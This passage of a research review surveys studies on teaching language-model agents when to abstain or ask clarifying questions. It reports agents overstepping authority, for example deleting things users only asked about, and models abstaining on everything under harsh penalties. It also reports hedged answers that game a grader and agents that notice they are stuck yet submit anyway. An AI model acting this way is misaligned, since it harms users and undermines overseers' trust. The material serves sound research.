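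To find out why, Gao and colleagues had both models respond to each question eight times before any training. They then looked at the groups of eight responses that can change how often a model abstains. Most of these groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such groups, abstaining has a positive advantage as long as it earns slightly more reward than a wrong answer. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, learning to abstain on a hopeless question probably makes it more likely to abstain on one it could have learned to answer. They call this the abstention trap.

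Their alternative, KARL, changes the reward depending on whether any response in a group is right. If at least one is, the question counts as solvable, so a right answer earns +1, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is, an abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer −1. After GRPO normalizes the rewards within each group, groups with a right answer produce the same advantages as under the right-or-wrong reward, and groups without one produce the same advantages as under the ternary reward.

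Wei and colleagues had tried a similar idea. Before training, they sampled 256 responses to each question from the model and marked the question as beyond its knowledge if none was correct. Rewarding abstention on those questions made the ternary reward slightly less effective, perhaps because the labels became outdated as the model learned. KARL avoids outdated labels by judging each question again whenever it comes up in training.

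KARL's reward still pushes the model towards abstention in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, so Gao and colleagues divided training into two stages:

- In the first stage, half of the questions use the right-or-wrong reward, under which groups without a right answer have no effect. The other half use KARL's reward, which keeps the model from forgetting how to abstain.
- In the second stage, every question uses KARL's reward, so the model learns to abstain on questions it still consistently gets wrong.

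Both stages are necessary. Without the second, Llama-3.1-8B got 50.6% of questions right but 31.4% wrong. When the first stage used only KARL's reward, the model abstained on half of all questions and got 36.0% right. When the first stage used only the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped abstaining. The second stage couldn't reverse this, because the model no longer produced abstentions to reward.

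The table below shows the main results on NaturalQuestions. The last two columns again show the score when a wrong answer loses 1 or 3 points, and a model that always abstained would score 0 in both.

| Model and training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instructions only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Llama, right-or-wrong | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
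| Llama, ternary | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −7.4 |
| Qwen, instructions only | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 | −110.5 |
| Qwen, right-or-wrong | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% | −26.0 | −152.0 |
| Qwen, ternary | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 | −3.4 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 | −46.3 |

KARL clearly preserves more right answers than the fixed ternary reward, but whether it is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. For Llama, KARL scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 1.5 points. For Qwen, the ternary reward is better even at λ = 1, the value it was designed for. Qwen could answer few of the questions correctly, so it should abstain on most of them, and an abstention rate of 83% is not in itself a failure.

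Gao and colleagues rank the methods by a different score, which puts KARL first for both models. That score favors models that answer often. Qwen gets 44.9 points with instructions alone and 26.0 after ternary training, even though it produced almost nine times as many wrong answers with instructions alone.

KARL is lenient because it counts a question as solvable if at least one answer in a group is right. If a model answers a question eight times with a 10% chance of being right each time, this happens 57% of the time. KARL then penalises abstention, even though a model with 10% confidence should abstain unless mistakes do very little harm. Whether a question counts as solvable also depends on the size of the group. A model that is right 30% of the time will get no right answers in about 6% of groups of eight but 24% of groups of four. In Gao and colleagues' test with groups of four, right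 answers fell from 42.7% to 32.2% and abstentions rose to 56.8%.

The two studies also differ in how cautious the ternary reward made their models. Wei and colleagues' Llama model, tested on NaturalQuestions without web pages, got 43.8% of the questions right and 30.9% wrong, and abstained on about a quarter. The model in Gao and colleagues' comparison abstained on more than half. Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG and Gao and colleagues on NaturalQuestions, which may explain part of the gap.

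Models can also learn to offer an answer while expressing doubt, so that the response can count as right if the answer is correct and as an abstention if it isn't. Gao and colleagues found that training encouraged such ambiguous responses when a language model alone sorted responses into right, wrong and abstained. They therefore searched each response for phrases such as "I don't know" first, and sent only the remaining responses to the language model. A coding agent could hedge in a similar way by choosing a date format and adding a comment that the format may need checking.

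### When the penalty is too large

Mohamadi and colleagues tested a wide range of penalties on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, using puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. They trained a separate copy of the model for each value of the penalty, λ.

With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and was wrong about 15% of the time. With the penalty λ at 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones. With λ = 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles early in training, but later on only about 10%. With λ = 20, it abstained on everything.

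A model trained at λ = 20 could have scored much better by answering the easier puzzles than by abstaining on everything. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the λ = 10 model with a penalty of 20 for each mistake, it still averaged 0.559 points per puzzle, compared with 0 for always abstaining.

The training algorithm may explain why the size of the penalty had so much effect. Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, the advantage of abstaining is 0.75 when λ is 1 and 15 when λ is 20. Removing the division makes training sensitive to the harm of a mistake, but also makes the early push towards abstention much stronger. The reward also included a penalty of λ/2 for responses that were badly formatted or too long. At λ = 20, a response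 that ran out of space would lose 10 points, and "I don't know" is short enough to avoid that penalty.

The results were less extreme on difficult mathematics problems. As λ rose from 0 to 10, a larger model's rate of wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, while its abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. At λ = 1, this model, Qwen3.5-4B, got 87.6% of problems right and 6.25% wrong. It had first gone through a short period of reinforcement learning to learn the required format, which may have made the later training more stable.

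A separate model for each level of risk would be inconvenient for a coding agent, which might have to format a date and delete a database in the same session. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore trained one model on a mixture of penalties and stated the current penalty in each question. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but by only 8 percentage points over the full range, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained on the average penalty did slightly better overall, so changes in the penalty may have acted mostly as noise during training.

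Berant and colleagues' assistant responded much more strongly to a stated penalty. Imitating the best actions at each penalty level may teach a model to use the penalty more reliably than reinforcing its own samples does, but the tasks and models also differed.

### Stopping partway through an answer

Signs that a model is unlikely to succeed may appear only halfway through a long chain of reasoning. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats abstention as a special token that the model can produce at any point and that ends the answer immediately. The reward is 1 for a right final answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a fixed amount r between 0 and 1 for abstaining. The model should abstain as soon as its chance of finishing with a right answer falls below r.

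Suppose the reward for abstaining, r, is 0.5 and a model begins a problem with a 60% chance of success. Partway through, it makes a mistake that reduces the chance to 30%. Stopping now raises the expected reward from 0.3 to 0.5. A rule based only on the question would have let the model continue to the end.

Davidov and colleagues prove that if the model's true chance of success is known at every token, this rule is never worse than always finishing, or than deciding from the question alone whether to answer. A rule that waits until a set later point can occasionally do better, because a model may recover from a bad start. Davidov and colleagues also note that a fixed r doesn't account for how much work remains, even though a nearly finished solution may be worth completing at moderate confidence.

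In the theory, abstention is one of the policy's own actions, but the practical version is a monitor. This very small neural network uses the model's internal activations at each token to estimate the chance that the final answer will be right. It is trained on completed attempts and doesn't change the model that does the reasoning.

Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, answered 16% of competition-level mathematics problems correctly. When the monitor stopped it on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. At the same stopping rate, a Qwen model that started at 43% got 91% right with the monitor and 75% with the best fixed-point method.

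This design isn't pushed towards never or always abstaining, because its estimate isn't trained to maximise the reward for answering or abstaining. Its builders can use a separate set of problems to set the threshold for any abstention rate they want, and the actual rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. But the rate they choose, whether 10% or 90%, may still be wrong for the task. To base the threshold on the harm of a mistake instead, they need accurate probabilities, and Davidov and colleagues found that the estimates could be more accurate.

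### From abstention to help requests

An agent that asks for help can still earn the full reward because a request, unlike an abstention, brings in information and lets the task continue. The argument that right-or-wrong grading makes guessing a better strategy than abstaining therefore doesn't apply directly to help requests.

Suppose a coding agent makes eight attempts at the date column under a right-or-wrong reward. It guesses in six of them, and three guesses are right. If it abstains in the other two, each abstention has an advantage of −0.77. If it instead asks in those two, and the answers lead to the right format, each request has an advantage of +0.77. Training would then discourage asking only if the penalty for a question were larger than the reward its answer adds.

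GRPO's division by the standard deviation creates a similar problem for help requests. Suppose the existing code contains a clue, so all eight attempts get the format right, but two of them ask an unnecessary question. Each request has an advantage of −1.73 whether asking subtracts 0.2 from the reward or only 0.002. A tiny penalty meant to discourage pointless questions may therefore discourage them much more strongly than intended, and the agent may also ask less often when it does need help.

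An agent trained to ask for help can also get stuck. If it never asks during training, it can't learn that asking helps, however large the reward. Constant asking is less harmful than constant abstention, because an agent that always asks may still finish its tasks. For the same reason, constant asking is harder to notice in training, especially if a simulated user answers every question patiently.

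An abstention can become a help request if something else takes over the task. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each puzzle first to their most cautious model and passed it to a less cautious one after every abstention. This produced 88.1% correct answers with an average of 2.2 models per puzzle, compared with about 84% for the model trained without a penalty. Help requests can also be treated as abstentions. Gao and colleagues describe a method called MASH, which trains a model to search for information when it is unsure, then counts each attempted search as an abstention when the model is in use.

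Most of these experiments used models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and questions with short, easily checked answers. Wei and colleagues also got results with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, whose average share of wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0% after training, with almost no change in right answers. But this model is still far weaker than current agents, and none of the experiments included a long task in which a person could answer a question and let the work continue.

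More capable agents may be more likely to end up never abstaining than always abstaining. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions it already answered correctly about 90% of the time, it abstained on only 0.5% of test questions and got 51% wrong. A coding agent that succeeds at nearly all its training tasks would have similarly few failures from which to learn when to stop.

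## How often current agents ask when a task is underspecified

The abstention experiments mostly used small models and short questions. In 2026, several research groups gave much stronger agents longer tasks with some necessary information removed. Most of these agents failed to ask about much of the missing information, although the latest models do considerably better.

### Planted gaps in coding and database tasks

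Trinh and colleagues' benchmark, HiL-Bench, contains 300 tasks, half on changing software and half on writing a database query. Annotators planted 1,131 information gaps, usually three to five per task. In 42% of the gaps, a detail is missing, as when a request to count "quick pit stops" gives no time limit. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request for "countries in the Middle East", a region people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in southern California.

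For HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models passed at most 5% of the time without the ask_human() tool, and that at least one model usually passed when it had all the information. They also rejected gaps that an agent could close by searching or guessing. The date column would probably be rejected, because a guess is right half the time. In the asking rule, p is close to zero and q is high for these tasks, so asking is almost always worthwhile. But every task has gaps, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent refrains from asking when nothing is missing.

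Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

- precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked
- recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps in the task
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4/50, or 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%. Resolving the same four gaps with five questions would have scored 80%. Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally, however much harm a missed gap would do, so it can't replace the asking rule.

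The table shows how often each model passed a task in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then with some of it missing and the option to ask.

| Model | Database: all information | Database: may ask | Database: Ask-F1 | Software: all information | Software: may ask | Software: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
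| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The pass rates fall so far partly because an agent has to resolve every gap in a task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each gap, it would resolve all four gaps in a typical task in about 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would do so at least once 36% of the time, which is close to its actual pass rate of 39.3%.

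None of the four models resolved more than 37% of the gaps in software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about ordinary engineering practice that they fill a gap with a common default and carry on.

Later models have improved. GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the software tasks and 27% of the database tasks. Muse Wonder 1.0 leads the Scale Labs leaderboard with a score of 79.67, followed by MuseSpark 1.3 with 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.32. Across both kinds of task, GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 29% and an Ask-F1 of 53%, and all three leaderboard scores are well above both figures.

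### Noticing a problem without asking about it

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures. When the two GPT models in the table failed, they mostly acted on false assumptions without noticing that information was missing. They asked only one or two questions per task. In one case, GPT-5.4 wrote a query that used a column for economic resilience, even though the documentation stated that the database had no such column. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only 36% of them were relevant.

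Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a different way, sometimes noting in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitting an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues count cases where an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up as alignment failures. On database tasks where Claude had no ask_human() tool, and so nobody to ask, nine of its 20 alignment failures (45%) followed this pattern. When it did have the tool, eight of another 20 (40%) did. The samples are small, but they suggest that an agent can recognise a problem and still not ask for help. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning could catch some of these cases, but Claude Code's classifier deliberately doesn't receive the agent's own messages.

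Agents that search the web and write long reports behave similarly. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as a time period or a technical term from research questions and gave the questions to three such agents. Most often the agents gave no sign that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and wrote the report without asking.

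In three of four conditions, reports in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than reports in which it noticed nothing missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps agents notice may be the hardest for them to fill by guessing. The reports' citations supported their claims about as well as before, so a reader could easily receive a report that is well sourced but answers the wrong question.

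### Gaps that appear only during the work

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether an agent could find the gaps before starting work. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests and the ask_human() tool, but no way to inspect the database, run queries or look up business rules. The share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, since both conflicting statements often appear in the request.

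This result supports the argument that the need for help often appears partway through a task. A monitor that reads only the initial request would probably also miss most of these gaps.

### Training an agent to find the gaps

Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning to find out whether training could improve an agent's questions. The agent received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a planted gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the fraction of gaps it had found. It received no reward for completing the task.

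In a task with four gaps, asking four questions that each find a gap scores 4 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.2, and asking nothing scores 0. Asking fifty questions that together find all four gaps scores 1.2 − 4.6 + 1 = −2.4. Finding one more gap adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so another question raises the expected reward whenever it has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. The reward therefore discourages indiscriminate questions but still encourages fairly speculative ones.

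Trinh and colleagues trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and pass rates all rose. Each version also asked better questions on the kind of task it hadn't been trained on, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to recognise uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone.

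But the model may also have learned that tasks of this type always contain several gaps, since all the training and test tasks did. Testing it on complete tasks would help separate the two explanations. This reward also requires a list of what each task is missing, which builders don't have for ordinary requests.

### When questions are costly

A fairer test of over-asking includes tasks that an agent can finish without help. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete versions of existing tasks by removing one or two pieces of information. They then ran agents on each version to see how much the missing information mattered. The agents always failed on some versions, sometimes succeeded on others, and reliably worked out what was missing on the rest.

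The tasks come from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of external tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro requires agents to fix problems in real code. The table shows the share of attempts in which each model asked a simulated user at least one question. The figure in brackets is the percentage-point change in the model's pass rate when it could ask.

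| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% (+32.0) | 87% (+6.5) | 81% (+22.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% (+31.0) | 48% (+7.1) | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% (+32.0) | 79% (+5.9) | 11% (0.0) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% (+26.0) | 18% (+4.8) | 12% (+4.0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% (+21.0) | 32% (+4.2) | 0% (−1.0) |

Asking rarely isn't always a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom asked about the code in SWE-Bench Pro, but it passed 79% of those tasks without help, more than any other model. GPT-5.2 needed help more and used it well, raising its pass rate from 69% to 91%. On TheAgentCompany, however, GPT-5.2 asked in almost five times as many attempts as Gemini 3 Pro, but its gain was only 1.7 points larger.

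Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's availability. In one version, the user was sitting with the agent and waiting to answer. In another, the user was very busy and the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The table covers 300 attempts at MCP-Atlas tasks under each instruction. Its last column shows how much being able to ask raised the average share of each task that the agent completed.

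| Description of the user | Questions asked | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Very busy | 124 | 16.7 |

Telling the agent that the user was busy cut questions by a third and the gain by 28%, which means many of the dropped questions would have been useful. Going from 124 to 186 questions raised the gain by 6.6 points, but the next 80 questions raised it by only 2.3. The agent also chose sensibly which questions to drop. It asked 0.99 questions per attempt when the missing information was essential and the user was waiting, but only 0.22 when it could infer the information and the user was busy.

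When Berant and colleagues raised the stated price of asking a question, Gemini 2.5 Flash incorrectly asked more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded correctly when they described the price in ordinary words.

### What early and late answers are worth

An answer helps less if it arrives after the agent has built the wrong thing. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (May 2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, using 84 of Pu and colleagues' incomplete tasks. They turned off the agents' ability to ask and supplied the missing information at a fixed point, such as after 10% of the actions the task normally takes.

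The table shows how often agents passed in at least one of three attempts. The "goal" is what the agent should produce, and the "input" is the file or data source it should use.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
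| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal loses most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through a task. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the agent has to ask within its first few. On SWE-Bench Pro, even an answer 90% of the way through is much better than none, perhaps because the agent can still revise the code it has written.

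Gulati and colleagues' results don't show that an answer in the second half of a task is generally worse than no answer, although they state this in their abstract. The clearest supporting example is the fall from 33% to 25% for inputs on MCP-Atlas, but it covers only 28 model-task pairs, so the fall amounts to about two of them.

In the same study, three models each made 100 attempts at tasks from TheAgentCompany with a simulated user available. GPT-5.2 asked for help in 52% of its attempts, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If these tasks are like those in MCP-Atlas, the questions came too late to help with most missing goals. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer of its attempts, 3% compared with 11%.

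Pu and colleagues had tested the same three models on the same benchmark and found far higher rates of asking: 87%, 79% and 32%. The two studies used different sets of tasks, but such large differences suggest that something besides the model affects how often an agent asks.

### How the surrounding software changes asking

One possible cause is the harness, the software that chooses what a model reads and carries out its tool calls. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of five models and four harnesses on 48 tasks, each in one complete version and six incomplete ones, for a total of 20,160 runs.

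Averaged over the models, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of incomplete tasks with a harness called NullClaw, but in only 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three harnesses. Average rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, though this ratio might not hold for other harnesses because NullClaw accounts for most of the variation between them. Still, a measured rate of asking depends on both the model and its harness, and developers may be able to make an agent ask more often by changing the harness instead of retraining the model.

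The type of missing information mattered too. When Huang and colleagues left out a rule, such as a ban on reading a protected file, agents finished 77.5% of tasks but followed the missing rule in only 4.7% of runs. No run both finished the task and obeyed every rule.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this study, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of an answer by scoring each run in which an agent asked a question as that agent's average result on the complete task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when a rule was missing. Because agents succeeded on about 76.5% of complete tasks, these gains imply that they asked in roughly 30% or more of the runs with a missing goal but only about 4% of the runs with a missing rule.

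An agent that doesn't know a rule exists has no obvious reason to ask about it. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, greater potential damage didn't prompt agents to ask questions either. A monitor could enforce a rule the agent has never seen, but only if the monitor's builders thought to write it down.

### Agents that exceed their authority

A user who asks which e-mails to delete hasn't given the agent permission to delete them. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks of this type from 44 real cases. The agents could complete every task within their authority, but nothing in the software stopped them from exceeding it. They could also ask a simulated user questions.

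Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high reasoning effort (19.1%). It was not significantly lower in tasks where the unauthorised action would cause direct harm (17.9%) than in matched tasks without direct harm (20.8%).

Agents asked the user a question before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often (45.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%). Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked and 21.6% of the runs in which they didn't, so more than three quarters of the overstepping happened in runs without a question.

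This comparison doesn't prove that asking prevented violations, because agents may ask more often when they would have been careful anyway. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, and the association remained. Even if asking caused the whole difference, an agent that always asked would still overstep its permissions in 14% of runs, so some other safeguard is needed as well.

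### What simulated users leave out

Simulated users make these experiments cheap and repeatable, but some are less helpful than a person would be. In HiL-Bench, if an agent asks about two missing details in one question, the simulated user answers only one of them. An agent that has learned to combine related questions for a busy colleague would therefore do worse on the benchmark. The simulated user also recognised only 91% of valid questions in a check against human judgements, so it sometimes replies "irrelevant question" to a sensible one.

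In other ways, simulated users are too helpful, because they are always available and know what the task requires. Zhang and colleagues point out that real people may give inconsistent instructions, change their minds, be unavailable, or be influenced by how an agent words its request. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the burden on the user's time. In terms of the asking rule, most of these experiments set q too high and c close to zero, which exaggerates the value of asking.

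People also may not yet know the answer to an agent's question. Wen and colleagues collected 203 cases in which junior researchers had reworded a question after reading an agent's first report. In 176 of them, the final question contained information that the original lacked. Some of the researchers may have realised what they wanted only after seeing the first report, in which case an early question from the agent would not have helped them.

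### Asking and interrupting in real use

The largest body of evidence from real users comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and other agents built on Anthropic's models. It found that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On complex tasks it did so more than twice as often, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study.

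The same notes give an interruption rate of 5% for newer users and about 9% for experienced ones. AgentLab's *Anthropic Research* reports that full automatic approval also rose with experience, from about 20% of sessions among new users to more than 40% among people with at least 750 sessions. New users who approve each action in advance have less need to interrupt, so the higher interruption rate among experienced users doesn't necessarily mean they trusted the agent less.

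Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports that Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), gather diagnostic information (21%) or clarify a vague request (13%). People most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context (32%). In some of those cases the agent presumably failed to ask for something it needed, although people may also have offered information the agent could have found itself. A simulated user that speaks only when the agent asks would never volunteer this context.

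These figures describe Claude Code before Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans. Auto mode discourages clarifying questions, so the agent may now ask less often. Cursor's coding agent also has a mode in which a classifier reviews actions, and Cursor reports that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in that mode.

None of these figures measures how often an agent should have asked and didn't, but users' complaints give some indication. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 reported failures in how agents carried out their work. In 4.2% of those failures, the agent took a consequential action without asking, and in 1.2% it asked needlessly.

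Mittal and colleagues warn that these shares don't measure how common each failure is. People may be more likely to post about a deleted database than about an unnecessary question, which would exaggerate the difference. But in a survey of 73 experienced users, they found that people considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. A customer notices a needless question immediately but may never learn that the agent guessed her date format.

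## Whether training can teach an agent when to ask

Ordinary training does little to encourage questions. Several research groups have changed the training to reward useful questions. Their agents ask far more often, but this training required information that builders rarely have about real requests.

### Why ordinary training discourages questions

Developers often train chat models on preference labels. An annotator reads a conversation, compares two possible next replies and marks the better one. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that these labels favour an immediate answer because the annotator doesn't see where a clarifying question would have led. A complete answer that assumes one meaning of the request looks more helpful than a question that doesn't yet give the user an answer. They offer this as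 speculation and didn't measure the bias in human labels.

Zhang and colleagues instead judge each reply by its outcome one exchange later. A simulated user answers any clarifying question, the model responds again, and the label depends on whether that final response is what the user wanted. Suppose ten people request a date column, and six want the day first while four want the month first. Answering immediately with the day first satisfies six. Asking first can satisfy all ten, so the question gets the better label. If all ten want the day first, the two options tie, and the method breaks the tie in favour of answering.

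Models trained on these labels scored 4–5% higher on their final answers than models trained on single-reply labels, and were slightly better at choosing between asking and answering. But the tie rule barely penalizes questions, which is equivalent to setting c just above zero in the asking rule. Even if 99 people in 100 wanted the day first, the tie rule would still favor asking, because asking satisfies one more person.

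As with abstention, outcome rewards can't reinforce questions that the model never asks. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, started with a model that never asked any. They first trained it to imitate about 1,300 conversations chosen to teach clarification, but it still asked no questions in tests. After reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, it asked questions in response to only 8.7% of ambiguous requests.

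### How CIGAsk rewards a question

Li and colleagues developed a method called CIGAsk to solve this problem. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answers questions about company accounts, and GPT-4o plays a user who knows the intended meaning. In one case, the user asked for an "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covered two years. A model without this training asked for more context, but the user only reworded the request, and the model gave the wrong amount. The trained model asked which period the user meant and got the amount right.

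The reward has three parts:

- An outcome reward measures how closely the words of the final answer match the right one, on a scale from 0 to 1 (F1).
- An information-gain reward scores each question by its reply. A second model estimates the probability of the right answer with the reply in the conversation and again with the reply removed. The reward is 0.3 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, with the logarithm limited to between −0.5 and 2.
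- An ambiguity bonus depends on whether annotators labelled the request ambiguous. On an ambiguous request, the model gains 0.3 if it asks at least one question and loses 0.3 if it asks none. On a clear request, it loses 0.3 if it asks and gets 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the second model gives the customer's date format a probability of 0.5 before her reply and 0.95 after it. The natural logarithm of 0.95/0.5 is 0.64, so the reward for the question is 0.19. Asking "Could you tell me more?" would probably leave the probability at 0.5, for a reward of zero.

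The bonus favours asking. If a request has probability a of being ambiguous, asking earns 0.3a − 0.3(1 − a) on average and not asking earns −0.3a, so asking is better whenever a is above one third. If the model also earned 0.3 for not asking about a clear request, the threshold would be one half. These thresholds leave out the value of the answer itself and the way GRPO, the training algorithm, rescales rewards within each group.

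### What each part of the reward contributes

Li and colleagues retrained the model with parts of the reward removed. The table shows how often each version asked at least one question and the F1 score of its final answers.

| Reward used in training | Asked, ambiguous requests | Asked, clear requests | F1, all requests | F1 after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 | 0.657 |
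| Outcome and information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 | 0.733 |
| Outcome and ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 | 0.700 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 | 0.768 |

The ambiguity bonus accounts for most of the increase in asking. Information gain has less effect on how often the agent asks, probably because the algorithm compares information-gain scores only among questions in the same group of five attempts. A lone question in a group has nothing to be compared with, so it earns no information-gain reward. The bonus has a similar limit. If none of the five attempts asks about an ambiguous request, all five lose 0.3 and the penalty cancels out.

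Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so even a modest rate of asking about clear requests adds many unnecessary questions. Out of 1,000 requests, the fully trained model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. About three in five of its questions would therefore be about clear requests. The method doesn't always have this result. When applied to Google's Gemma-2-9B, it produced a model that asked about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones.

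It is less certain whether the questions improved the answers. Adding information gain to the outcome reward raised F1 by 0.053, but the share of requests with a question rose only from about 4% to 6%. So few extra questions can't explain the higher F1. Either the model's direct answers also improved, or the two training runs differed by chance. Li and colleagues ran each version with only one random seed. When they changed the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5, F1 fell to about 0.70, lower than with no bonus. This erratic pattern suggests that chance plays a large part in the F1 scores, though chance could hardly account for the jump from 8.7% to 76.3% in the rate of asking.

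Even if the questions caused the entire rise in F1 from 0.683 to 0.795, they aren't always worth asking. The fully trained model asks questions of about 31 more people in every 100 than the version trained with only an outcome reward. Assuming one question per person, the extra questions are worthwhile only if each burdens the user by less than about 0.36 of the value of a right answer.

### Who scores the questions

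Li and colleagues keep the scoring model frozen during training. If the policy scored its own questions, the score for the same question could change from one update to the next. When they let the policy do this, it asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests and F1 fell to 0.607, a worse result than leaving information gain out altogether.

In some settings, however, a policy can score its own questions. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a reply changes the probability of the agent's next action by comparing the real conversation with one in which "No information found." replaces the reply. This requires neither the right answer nor an ambiguity label. The method gives this signal the most weight when every attempt in a group has the same outcome, which is when GRPO would otherwise learn nothing. Across three benchmarks, it beat other GRPO-based methods by 14–16%.

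Kong and colleagues also prove that success requires a minimum amount of information. If two date formats are equally likely and the code holds no clue, an agent that is right 95% of the time must gain at least 0.71 bits on average, where 1 bit would settle the format. But information doesn't guarantee success. A misleading reply can change the agent's next action as much as a helpful one, and both then earn the same reward for information. When the weight on this reward was set to 2, four times the highest value in the main experiments, agents sought too much feedback and did worse on their tasks.

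### Rewards based on what is missing

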